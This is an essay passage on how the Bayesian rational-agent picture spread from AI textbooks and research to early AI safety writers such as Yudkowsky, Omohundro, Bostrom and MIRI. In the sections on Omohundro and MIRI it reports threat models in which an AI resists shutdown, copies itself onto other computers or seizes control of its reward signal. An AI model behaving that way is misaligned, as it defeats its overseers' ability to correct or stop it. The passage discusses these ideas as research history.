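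Only the utility-based agent comes close to what the first section called a blueprint. Russell and Norvig apply their definition of rationality to all four designs, and they note that an agent can often do well without explicit knowledge of the performance measure. One of their examples is a calculator's square-root function, which starts with a guess and corrects it until the answer is accurate to 15 digits. It does this without containing a table of square roots or any description of success. They write that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function", which is weaker than claiming that it contains one. They also call the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, and apply it to a clock.

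Students therefore learned to judge every machine by its expected performance, and that using explicit utilities was one of four ways to design one. But because the taxi designs progressed from reflexes to utilities, a student could easily conclude that the most intelligent machines would literally calculate expected utility.

### What filled the chapters

Russell and Norvig had a good reason to teach probability. In 1995 they classified ten sample tasks, from chess to medical diagnosis, and in seven of them the agent can't be certain what its actions will lead to. Yet the book contained a great deal besides probability. Each edition had 27 chapters, divided roughly as follows:

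| Subject | 1995 | 2003 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and games | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Logic and knowledge representation | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability and decisions | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Learning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Introduction, language, perception, robotics, philosophy | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Logic and planning fell from eight chapters to six, and probability rose from four to five. The new chapter covered reasoning over time, including hidden Markov models and Kalman filters. Even in 2010, logic and planning took up about 246 pages, compared with 213 for probability and decisions. This comparison understates probability a little, because by then one of the learning chapters was also about probabilistic models. One of the four learning chapters was on neural networks in 1995, but none was in 2003. In 2010 neural networks took up ten pages of a book more than a thousand pages long.

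Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) was more Bayesian in its presentation than in its contents. The cover shows Thomas Bayes with Aristotle, Alan Turing and the chess champion Garry Kasparov, and the book explains that Bayes's ideas about probability "underlie much of modern AI technology". Part of a Bayesian network for medical diagnosis appears behind the title. In the preface, Russell and Norvig say they have tried to fit what is known into a common framework, and apologise to researchers whose subfields are less recognisable as a result. This makes the book less reliable as evidence about the field. The framework, built around the idea of an agent, was their way of organising other people's work. An instructor could leave it out and still teach the algorithms, since a method for searching through chess moves works the same way whether or not anyone calls the program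 an agent.

The book's 2010 acknowledgements list Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky among well over a hundred people thanked for especially helpful comments. At least two early safety writers therefore knew the book by then, though the list doesn't show when they first read it or what they took from it.

Nils Nilsson also built his textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A New Synthesis* (1998), around agents. According to *Nilsson's New Synthesis*, a column about the book, he started with agents that only react and gradually added abilities, including neural networks, genetic programming, search, Bayesian networks and planning. Nilsson already knew Russell and Norvig's textbook, having published a twelve-page review of its first edition, *Stuart J. Russell, Peter Norvig* (1996). In his book, too, Bayesian networks were one ability among many, which shows that an author could organize a textbook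 around agents without making probability the foundation of AI.

In the late 1990s, a lecturer could choose a textbook that advertised logic in its title, *Computational Intelligence: A Logical Approach* (1998) by David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel. Du Boulay's *N. J. Nilsson, Artificial Intelligence* reviewed it in the field's leading journal alongside books by Nilsson, by Russell and Norvig, and by Dean, Allen and Aloimonos. Poole and Mackworth called their next textbook, published in 2010, *Foundations of Computational Agents*. Titles are weak evidence, but these two suggest that agents had become a better selling point than logic.

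Advanced books moved much further towards probability. *Probabilistic Robotics* (2005), by Sebastian Thrun, Wolfram Burgard and Dieter Fox, taught readers to build robots that keep a probability for each place they might be, much like the belief in a POMDP. Christopher Bishop's 1995 textbook was titled *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*. His *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) kept a chapter on neural networks but presented much of the subject from a Bayesian point of view. Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009) covered the family of models that includes Bayesian networks in more than 1,200 pages. A graduate student in robotics or machine learning in 2009 probably met far more Bayesian material than an undergraduate in a general AI course.

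### What researchers worked on

An often repeated anecdote suggests that the probabilistic approach also dominated at conferences. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt recall that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a conference that began in 1987, pointed out a pattern in the submissions. Papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while papers on support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods were more likely to be.

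Simard and colleagues give no figures, and as defenders of neural networks they had a reason to repeat the remark. The pattern could also have arisen because the weaker papers that year happened to be about neural networks, rather than because reviewers disliked the term. Still, the organisers of a conference with "neural" in its name thought the pattern worth mentioning.

Neural networks performed better than their reputation suggested. Simard and colleagues thought research on them had slowed because people believed that training one required "arcane black magic". They trained a convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, to read handwritten digits. It misread 0.4% of 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Part of the advantage came from extra training images made by bending the originals,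 much as an unsteady hand might. With simpler distortions, like those used with the support vector machine, the two methods tied at 0.6%.

Support vector machines were the most important of the favoured non-Bayesian methods. A support vector machine can learn to separate spam from other email using labelled examples. It treats each email as a point in a space with many dimensions and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between the two kinds. Only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. The machine can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. If the two kinds overlap, it allows some examples on the wrong side, with a penalty for each. The method needs no prior and produces a boundary rather than a probability.

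The mathematics behind this method, statistical learning theory, goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the late 1960s. It tells a designer how far to trust a program's success on the examples it learned from. The theory assumes that old and new examples come independently from the same source, but nothing about what that source is like. If a program picks one of N possible rules after seeing m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

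error on new examples ≤ error on old examples + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m]

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022. A rule that got 3% of the old examples wrong should therefore get no more than about 5.2% of new ones wrong, unless the program was trained on one of the 5% of samples that are misleading. Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended the result to infinitely many rules by counting the different ways those rules can label a set of examples.

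The 95% here is a frequency in John Venn's sense. It measures how often samples mislead, not how strongly anyone should believe a rule. Researchers therefore had a respectable explanation of why learning works that didn't use degrees of belief. A Bayesian can answer that preferring a wide gap amounts to a prior favouring simple boundaries, but a similar answer could be given for almost any successful method, which is also the weakness of calling natural selection Bayesian.

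A count of research papers also suggests that no single method dominated. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, searched the abstract of every paper in the AI section of the arXiv, an online archive, up to November 2018. The biggest change she found was a move away from hand-written rules by the early 2000s, with words such as "logic" and "rule" becoming less common and "data" and "performance" more common. Learning from data in general replaced the rules, and neural networks, Bayesian networks, Markov methods, evolutionary algorithms and support vector machines were in "steady competition" throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

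In the same article, Hao says Bayesian networks reigned in the 1990s and support vector machines in the 2000s. This fits with steady competition only if the reigning technique was the most fashionable of several, not the one most people used. She cautions that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of each year's work. The figures for the 1990s, which matter most for judging how dominant Bayesian networks were, are therefore the least reliable.

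Hao's categories also divide the probabilistic approach. Her chart shows Markov methods competing with Bayesian networks, although hidden Markov models are Bayesian networks and Markov decision processes belong to the theory of rational agents. Counting the two categories together would make probability look stronger, but it would not make the rational-agent approach look equally strong, because most uses of hidden Markov models involve no agent.

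### Robots, evolution and speech

In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that AI became more varied after the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, built robots that acted without planning. He took the idea from insects, which move fluidly and cooperate on complex tasks with tiny brains. By the early 2000s, a company he founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

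Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which start with a set of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombine parts of them, giving more weight to the parts that performed well. The related field of artificial life studied populations of programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time. When the philosopher Andy Clark surveyed AI in 1996, he listed symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life as the three main approaches, and included Brooks's robots and genetic algorithms in artificial life. He did not list probability, although Pearl's book had come out eight years earlier.

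Haigh also recalls interviewing the AI group at Manchester University as a student in 1994. Two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and they argued with a colleague so committed to formal logic that he thought "AI" should stand for "automated inference". The group's professor described most of AI as "thrashing around". One department is weak evidence, but its members clearly did not think the field had settled on a theory.

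Some of the greatest successes of probabilistic methods came from people who did not think they were doing AI. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM began to build speech recognisers from hidden Markov models. Jelinek's program used the probability that one word follows another, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that a machine would need broad knowledge of the world to make sense of a sentence. The program learned these probabilities from large amounts of text, and the best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process each sentence.

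By about 1992 statistical methods had also entered the mainstream of research on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammar, and were displacing hand-written rules. These systems used probability on a large scale, but they were a long way from the rational agent. They pursued no goals of their own, and their numbers came from counting words rather than from an expert's beliefs. As Haigh notes, the numbers did not correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, whereas Pearl had imagined networks whose links a person could use to explain a conclusion. (Haigh places Pearl at Berkeley, but he worked at UCLA.)

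### One theory, many methods

Haigh quotes Russell's later claim that, within a few years of Pearl's work, leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps had adopted a probabilistic approach, "often called simply the *modern*" approach. Russell had helped popularize that name by putting it on the cover of his textbook. His account is hard to reconcile with Hao's counts and Haigh's history if it describes most researchers' everyday work, but it is much more plausible as a description of theory.

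By the 2000s, the rational agent was the most developed single theory of a complete machine that perceives, learns and acts. Logic could represent what a machine knew, but offered little guidance on how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely benefit. Statistical learning theory could show when a rule learned from examples was trustworthy, but the designer still had to decide what the machine should do with the rule. Brooks had working robots and a strong argument against elaborate planning, but no general measure of how good a machine's choices were. Expected utility could at least be used to score all of these machines, which is why Russell and Norvig could fit so many subjects into one book.

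Few working programs used the whole theory of expected utility. Speech recognisers and the released version of the Office Assistant used probabilities but not utilities. Support vector machines used neither. Logic-based planning programs had goals but were usually designed as if their actions would work. An AI researcher in 2005 could therefore accept expected utility as the right standard and still spend an entire career on programs that did not calculate it.

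The answer also depends on which researchers we count. Probability was strong at NIPS, and the workshop on uncertainty that Cheeseman and Lemmer had started was devoted to it. Haigh reports that symbolic methods remained so dominant at the general AI conferences that neural network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found that few were interested. By then, researchers who called their work AI often went to different meetings from those who were best at learning from data.

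### The retreat from general intelligence

Most of this work was not aimed at general intelligence. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," Brooks complained in 1991, accusing the field of retreating into specialised subproblems. He was exaggerating, and promoting his own alternative. Doug Lenat's team on the Cyc project, for example, spent the whole period writing down common sense as logical statements so that a machine could reason about everyday life. Neither Cyc nor Brooks's robots were Bayesian in design, so even researchers with broad ambitions did not agree that probability was the way to achieve them.

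There seems to be no count of how many mainstream researchers were trying to build a general intelligence, but indirect evidence suggests a small minority. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986 and reached its lowest point around 1999. Two general conferences had once dominated the field, but when attendance recovered in the early 2010s, researchers were spread over about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision. The probabilistic systems that researchers built, such as Pathfinder and Lumière, were just as specialised. In the 2010 edition of their textbook, Russell and Norvig gave the question "What If AI Does Succeed?" about two pages at the end.

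Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent was completely general. In 1995 they wrote that designers could make compact agents for "a limitless variety of tasks in a limitless variety of environments". A few pages later, they wrote that an automated taxi was still somewhat beyond existing technology, and they repeated this in 2010. Their definition, in the standard textbook, covered generally intelligent machines, but few mainstream researchers were prepared to predict how such a machine would work.

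## What did early safety writers say a general AI would be?

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky proposed a design for a generally intelligent machine that would help people and would still want to help them after rewriting its own program many times. The Singularity Institute published the proposal, which is almost as long as a book.

### A goal system that runs on Bayes' rule

The AI in this design has a few ultimate goals. It assigns value to anything else only as a means to those goals, and the value depends on how confident it is that the means will work. Yudkowsky calls this value "desirability", but the calculation is ordinary expected utility.

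In his main example, an AI with a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor wants to make a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it notices that noises follow flashes of light, and it becomes 80% confident that the flashes cause the noises. If they do, a flash works 95% of the time. A noise is worth 100, and flashing the monitor costs 1. Leaving aside the chance of real lightning at the same moment, flashing the monitor is worth 0.80 × 0.95 × 100 − 1 = 75, so the AI tries it and hears nothing. Silence had a probability of 5% if flashes cause noises and was certain if they don't, so its confidence falls to:

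0.80 × 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.17

A second silent flash lowers the probability to about 1%. A third would now have slightly negative expected utility, so the AI stops. A person might give up out of frustration, but this AI needs no counterpart to pain or frustration because Bayes' rule serves the same function.

The AI learns from its programmers in the same way. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries, and a programmer then types that statement. If the AI expects a programmer to type it with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.0001 if it is false, its confidence rises to 99.9%. The 0.0001 matters far more than the 0.9. If the 0.9 were only 0.3, the AI would still end up 99.7% confident. Programmers who exaggerate lose this influence. If one in five of the statements they label "99% certain" turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to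 read "99%" as 80%.

This is a blueprint in the sense of the first section, because the machine stores probabilities and values and multiplies them. Yudkowsky also writes in the glossary that in correct reasoning, Bayes' rule "controls the binding between all sensory information and all beliefs". But the two sections that contain these examples take up about 15 of nearly 280 pages. Much of the rest is about how to keep the AI's goals from going wrong, and he refers readers to a separate document for a theory of how the AI thinks. In the thunderstorm example, the AI already has the idea at the start that flashes cause noises, and Bayes' rule does not explain where it got that idea.

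The design also differs from the textbook agent, which is given its utility function. Yudkowsky's AI is unsure what its ultimate goals should be and treats what its programmers say about them as evidence. He was also describing the AI he thought people should build, so a reader could accept all of it without expecting other builders of AGI to use Bayes' rule.

### One principle or many?

A year later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky argued against looking for a single principle behind intelligence, which he called "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He compared its parts to the organs of an animal, which can't work at all without a heart. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain everything a mind does. In his account, researchers had said in turn that minds work because they are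 parallel, or distributed, or random, or because they use deduction or induction, and each time had built programs around that one idea and left out nearly everything else.

Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels, none of which was probability: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The theory that intelligence is Bayesian updating would seem to be another case of physics envy, the wish to explain a subject with one simple law. But he later described a conversion to Bayesian thinking, and by 2008 he was writing that every shortcut in reasoning works only to the extent that it approximates Bayesian reasoning.

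The two positions are compatible if Bayes explains why an intelligence works but doesn't specify how to build one. A car engine has hundreds of parts that no single formula describes, but the Carnot limit still applies to it. Even so, someone who read only the 2002 paper would not have expected an AGI to be Bayesian in design. The paper later appeared in print in a collection on artificial general intelligence (Yudkowsky, 2007), when Yudkowsky was already writing about Bayes on his blog.

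In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the goal of such a machine should be to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He said "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for the machine than "artificial intelligence". That name describes the machine's effect on the world, so it could also fit a machine that didn't use probabilities.

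Yudkowsky wanted the machine to prove that each change to itself was safe before making it, so that its goal would stay exactly the same. He asked for this much because small risks add up over many changes. If each change has a 99.9% chance of leaving the goal intact, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand changes. He contrasted this approach with self-modification that is "probabilistic in nature", such as directed evolution, which he listed among the ways to wipe out humanity. He also listed trying out designs until a few worked, without necessarily understanding why, and using more and more computing power.

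So in 2004 he thought that people could build a lethal AI with no theory of intelligence at all. He still described such machines in terms of utility, warning that an AI trained to make people smile might acquire a utility function that it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But this utility function describes what the training produced, which the builders neither specified nor would have wanted. The danger in this essay therefore doesn't depend on anyone following a Bayesian design.

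### Bayes as a way of keeping score

Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005) is mainly about how people should judge theories. It uses both calibration and a scoring rule. Under the rule, a forecaster gives a probability to each possible result, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual result. With logarithms to base 2, certainty in the right answer scores 0, a probability of one half scores −1, one quarter scores −2, and certainty in a wrong answer scores minus infinity.

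This rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects to score −0.88 if she says so, −1.10 if she says 90%, and −1 if she says 50%. A vague theory that would fit any result has to spread its probability over many outcomes, so it scores badly whatever happens.

This rule scores a weather service, a neural network and a gambler in the same way, however they arrived at their numbers. The essay therefore supports Bayes as a standard, but its scoring rule gives no reason to expect one design of machine over another.

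### Could Bayes-structure be false?

Yudkowsky's claim in *Searching for Bayes-Structure* applies to every mind with accurate beliefs, even one that represents no probabilities. One part of it, that a mind cannot come to match the world without taking in evidence, is close to a theorem. Information theorists measure the match between two things by their mutual information, the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. They have proved that a mind that learns about something only through its senses can't end up with more information about it than its senses provided, and no discovery about minds could refute this proof.

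But the theorem does not show that the mind has followed Bayes' rule. Suppose three doctors see the same positive mammogram. The first raises her probability of cancer from 1% to 7.8%, as Bayes' rule requires. The second raises his to 75%, which is too high. The third has learned the test backwards, so she lowers hers to 0.1% and would have raised it after a negative result. Anyone who knows how each doctor responds to the test can work out the result from any of their answers, so all three answers carry the same information about cancer, about 0.02 bits on average.

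Requiring beliefs to be accurate, meaning that they earn good scores, excludes the second and third doctors. Every successful mind then gives roughly Bayesian answers. But the Bayesian answer is by definition the one with the best expected score for someone with the right prior, so this means only that minds with good answers have answers close to the best ones. The requirement doesn't limit what happens inside those minds.

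A bolder version, which could be refuted, says that a reasoner always improves as its method comes closer to exact Bayesian calculation. It fails when time is short, because a rule of thumb may then work better than an exact calculation, as Horvitz argued. A defender can reply that the rule of thumb is the better approximation because it gives the better answer, but this returns to the version that nothing could refute. As an explanation of why minds work, Bayes-structure gives us a reason to look for the evidence behind any accurate belief, but it's a poor basis for forecasting what engineers will build.

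### Omohundro's argument from self-improvement

Omohundro did have a forecast, and he reached it without assuming that anyone would set out to build a Bayesian machine. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro observed that AI researchers used neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem provers and "all sorts of systems". He argued that self-improvement would push all of them towards the same design. His published paper on the subject lists Bayesian networks as just one of many possible starting points. The argument goes roughly as follows:

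1. A system with a goal will achieve more if it improves its own program, so a sufficiently capable one will try to.
2. Its later versions will change themselves too. To make sure they still serve its present goals, it has to state those goals clearly.
3. It will look for vulnerabilities, which are situations where it would use up resources and gain nothing by its own standards.
4. A system without vulnerabilities behaves as if it had a utility function and subjective probabilities, updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and maximised expected utility.
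5. Self-improving systems will therefore come to behave like this, whatever they were like at first.

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive around all three and end up where she started with less petrol. Beliefs can have the same kind of vulnerability, which a Dutch book exploits.

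Economists had usually derived expected utility from axioms of consistency, as Savage did. Omohundro recognized that an AI might not obey such axioms, particularly if it had evolved in a complicated way. Instead of assuming that it would, he argued that a system that violates them will lose time, space, matter or energy that it could have used for its goals.

He also explained why the argument should apply better to machines than to animals. He once watched a bird that came back every day for a month to attack its reflection in a car bumper. Evolution would remove this weakness only if enough birds encountered shiny bumpers, but a system that can read its own program could find such weaknesses before any situation exposed them. He therefore expected the rational agent of economics, which is a poor model of human beings, to be a much better model of AI.

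In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that any agent "must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" or be open to exploitation. Later in the talk he said that the utility function was "critical to have explicitly represented". The first claim is about behaviour and the second is about design. Together they describe a design that the machine would follow when redesigning itself, even if its original builders knew nothing about Bayesian methods.

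The theorem in step 4 supports only the first claim. The second depends on step 2, where Omohundro allows that programmers may at first leave the goals implicit in an algorithm. He expects the system to make them explicit so that it can pass them on. It might instead copy the whole algorithm, goals included, and improve only the parts around it. That would be clumsy, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

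Step 4 also assumes that the machine will accept every trade in at least one direction. A machine could instead refuse some trades in both directions, like the woman in the earlier betting example who named separate buying and selling prices. It would then avoid exploitation without behaving like any particular expected-utility maximiser, though it might miss some good bets.

Becoming consistent also takes resources, and Omohundro says a system will remove its irrational habits "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Exact inference is NP-hard, so removing all of them would often take too much computation, and a real machine would keep many. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim, that capable systems that can change themselves have some reason to become more consistent and will probably fix their most damaging mistakes first.

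Omohundro (2008) is best known for the behaviours he expected from such systems. He called them drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a machine can reach few goals once someone has switched it off. A chess robot would therefore resist being unplugged and try to copy itself onto other computers, even if its programmer had thought only about chess.

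This part of the argument hardly uses probability. A planning program built entirely from logic could work out that it would win no more games after losing power. It would need a good enough understanding of the world and a goal that extended into the future, but not a prior.

Omohundro accepted the field's picture of an economic agent with beliefs and a utility function, but he thought researchers were neglecting the utility function. In 2007 he said that beliefs were "what most of the discipline of AI worries about", and he saw his focus on the utility function as his main difference from other researchers.

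### The astronomer's hypotheses

Yudkowsky's clearest statement about how to build an AI is in his 2008 chapter on artificial intelligence and global risk. He writes that people building an AI to discover the orbits of the planets would need to know only the mathematics of Bayesian probability to write the program, and could leave the astronomy to the machine.

The example leaves out the initial hypotheses, which the builders would have to supply. Bayes' rule moves probability between hypotheses, so the program needs some to start with. If it considers only circular orbits, no amount of data will lead it to an ellipse. A person could add ellipses to the list, but would then be doing some of the astronomy for the program.

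Ray Solomonoff had proposed a way round this in 1964. His idea was to consider every computer program that could have produced the data, and to give shorter programs more weight. If x is the data so far, written as a string of zeros and ones, then:

M(x) = sum, over all programs p whose output begins with x, of 2^(−length of p)

The length is in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. (The programming language has to be one in which no program is the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1.) The probability that the next digit is a 1 is then:

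P(1 | x) = M(x followed by 1) ÷ [M(x followed by 0) + M(x followed by 1)]

This is Bayes' rule with a particular prior. Each program is a hypothesis, its weight is its prior, and the evidence eliminates every program that gets a digit wrong. Suppose the data are 0101010101, a 20-bit program prints "01" forever, and the shortest program that prints these ten digits and then a 1 is 30 bits long. The first program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If we ignore all other programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 is about 99.9%.

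Under the scoring rule from Yudkowsky's 2005 essay, Solomonoff's method has a guaranteed minimum total score on any sequence that a program produces. If a 20-bit program is producing the digits, that program is always part of the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2⁻²⁰ and the total score never falls below −20, even if the sequence goes on forever. The method therefore makes a limited number of serious mistakes and then predicts almost perfectly. An astronomer using it would not need a list of possible orbits, because the sum already includes a program that computes ellipses.

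Nobody can calculate M(x) exactly, because that would require knowing what every program prints. Many programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can tell which programs will eventually print another digit. Running the programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) toward its true value, but one never knows how close it is. The choice of programming language also affects the programs' lengths. This effect is limited by the length of a program that translates one language into another, so the choice becomes unimportant with enough data, but it can determine the prediction when there is little data.

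### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, a researcher in the theory of machine learning, extended it to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. In each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. AIXI follows:

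π* = the policy π for which the sum, over all programs q that fit the history so far, of 2^(−length of q) × R(q, π) is highest

Here R(q, π) is the total reward that policy π would earn from now until some final step if q were the true world. The agent acts, removes the programs that the new observation contradicts, and chooses again.

AIXI resembles the agent in a POMDP, except that it doesn't need a correct model of the world at the start. It begins with every computable model and uses experience to choose among them.

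Like Solomonoff's method, AIXI cannot be computed, and it adds a search through every possible policy. Hutter defined a version that considers only programs up to a given length and running time, which makes it computable in principle. The time it needs still doubles with each extra bit of program length. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, that means a factor of about 10³⁰¹. AIXI defines the Bayesian ideal precisely, but it is very far from a design that an engineer could use.

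### The ideal agent in 2014

The early safety writers expected an AGI to differ in some respects from the learning programs of their day. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute expected a future goal system "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", rather than an existing kind of agent that learns to maximise a reward. They wrote that such a reward-maximising agent might seize control of its own reward signal. It might also fail to become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

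Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Early in the book, he describes an optimal Bayesian agent whose prior makes simpler worlds more probable. He notes that its calculations are far too large for any computer, and suggests viewing AI as a search for tractable approximations that give up some optimality or generality but still perform well where it matters.

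Bostrom mentions Bayesian networks as work in this spirit. A mainstream researcher of 2005 would have objected to little of this, and Bostrom's agent is much the same as Russell and Norvig's with a universal prior added. The passage supports treating Bayes as a standard and, more loosely, as an explanation. It is too broad as a description of all AI, since few people who trained a support vector machine thought they were approximating a prior over possible worlds. Bostrom doesn't predict here that the first superintelligence will have a Bayesian design, and he also discusses routes that involve no such design, including copying a human brain into a computer.

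In the same year MIRI, as the Singularity Institute was now called, published its technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). In it, Soares and Fallenstein use the history of computer chess to explain why anyone would study an agent that nobody can build. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by following every line of play to the end. No computer can do that, but programmers needed the idea of searching a tree of moves before they could understand why their practical shortcuts worked. MIRI wanted a similar idea for general intelligence.

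Much of the agenda is about problems that the Bayesian ideal leaves unsolved. AIXI is separate from the world it reasons about, whereas a real machine is part of its world and could drop a hammer on its own processor. An agent that maximises a reward signal would also have an incentive to take control of the signal. An agent built instead to maximise something in the world, such as the amount of diamond, has to identify diamond in its own model of physics, which may not contain atoms as we describe them.

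Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is difficult because the agent has to know what would happen if it did something else. Suppose two copies of one program play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both will make the same move, so they would do better by cooperating. But if each copy treats the other's move as fixed, it will decide to betray the other.

The agenda's most basic objection to standard probability theory is that it assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what she knows. Soares and Fallenstein point out that Bayesian networks make the same assumption. Suppose someone drops a ball into a box containing a complicated machine of ramps and levers, and the ball will come out of one of two chutes. A reasoner can use probability theory if she is unsure which machine is in the box, but not if she knows exactly which machine it is and can't work out where the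 ball will go. Nearly all of a real AI's reasoning would involve this second kind of uncertainty, and none of the priors that researchers had proposed for it was fully satisfactory. One attractive candidate turned out to be impossible even to approximate by computer.

MIRI's researchers therefore treated the Bayesian ideal as a standard they hoped to repair. They thought a well-understood ideal would help people build an AI they had good reason to trust, but they did not claim that AGI would be built this way. They wrote that systems made from poorly understood heuristics might become superintelligent "for reasons we don't quite understand", and they thought it unlikely that anyone could then align those systems with human interests.

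## Where did they get the Bayesian picture?

Yudkowsky wrote the fullest account of how an early safety writer came to think in Bayesian terms. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he says he first called himself a Bayesian after an argument about a puzzle. A mathematician mentions that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. How likely is it that she has two boys?

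Before she speaks, the probability of two boys is 1/4 and the probability of one boy and one girl is 1/2. Yudkowsky reasoned that a mother with one of each was just as likely to say "at least one of them is a girl", so he halved the 1/2 to 1/4. The two cases were then equally likely, so his answer was 1/2. The other person told him this was the Bayesian answer and orthodox statisticians would say 1/3, because they count the possible families without guessing what a mother would say. Yudkowsky replied that 1/3 also depends on a guess, because it assumes that a mother with one of each is certain to mention the boy.

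He was right about the guess, but the two answers don't really belong to two schools of statistics. Bayes' rule also gives 1/3 if someone asks the mathematician whether at least one child is a boy and she says yes. The answer depends on how we learn that at least one is a boy.

He says that in 2001 he still thought of Bayes' rule as a neat tool with a surprising number of uses, and didn't believe there were mathematical laws of intelligence. His writing from the time only partly supports this. His 2002 paper on levels of organization argues against any single principle of intelligence, but *Creating Friendly AI* had already said that Bayes' rule governs how all beliefs connect to the senses. He may remember the change as sharper than it was. He warns readers that he sometimes finds it hard to recall the order of events in his life, let alone the year, so the essay is better evidence of which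 books mattered to him than of when he read them.

### The psychologists' gold standard

Yudkowsky next came across Bayes in psychology. A web page on behavioural economics mentioned some experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman without references. The results startled him so much that he emailed the page's author to ask whether they were real, and the author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper. He had no easy access to a university library and mostly read what was online. Around 2002 or 2003, an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, lost patience with this and bought him *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, the standard collection of such research.

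A 1973 experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky shows how they used Bayes' rule. They gave volunteers short descriptions of men and asked how likely each man was to be an engineer. They told half the volunteers that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other half that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given man is an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the second case (70/30 divided by 30/70). If a description warrants an answer of 50% in the first case, it should therefore get about 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

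The volunteers knew how to use the proportions, since they did so correctly when they had no description. But a description with no useful information about the man's job was enough to make them answer 50% for both groups.

In this research, psychologists treat Bayes' rule as the right answer and measure people's errors by their distance from it. Yudkowsky says that seeing Bayes held up as a gold standard moved his thinking forward, though not all the way. The experiments could hardly show more than that Bayes was a standard, because the volunteers nearly ignored the prior, and they were the only kind of general intelligence anyone had seen. A defender of Bayes-structure can say that the volunteers would have reasoned better by using the prior, but an engineer could just as well conclude that a mind can be generally intelligent while updating its beliefs badly.

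### Jaynes and his robot

By Yudkowsky's account, E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* changed his mind. Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, spent decades arguing that probability extends ordinary logic to cases where we lack the information for a proof. He died in 1998 and the book came out in 2003, but a partial draft is dated June 1994, and the manuscript had been available online, according to Toffoli's 2004 review of the book, *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot*. Someone who read mainly online could therefore have found it years before it was published.

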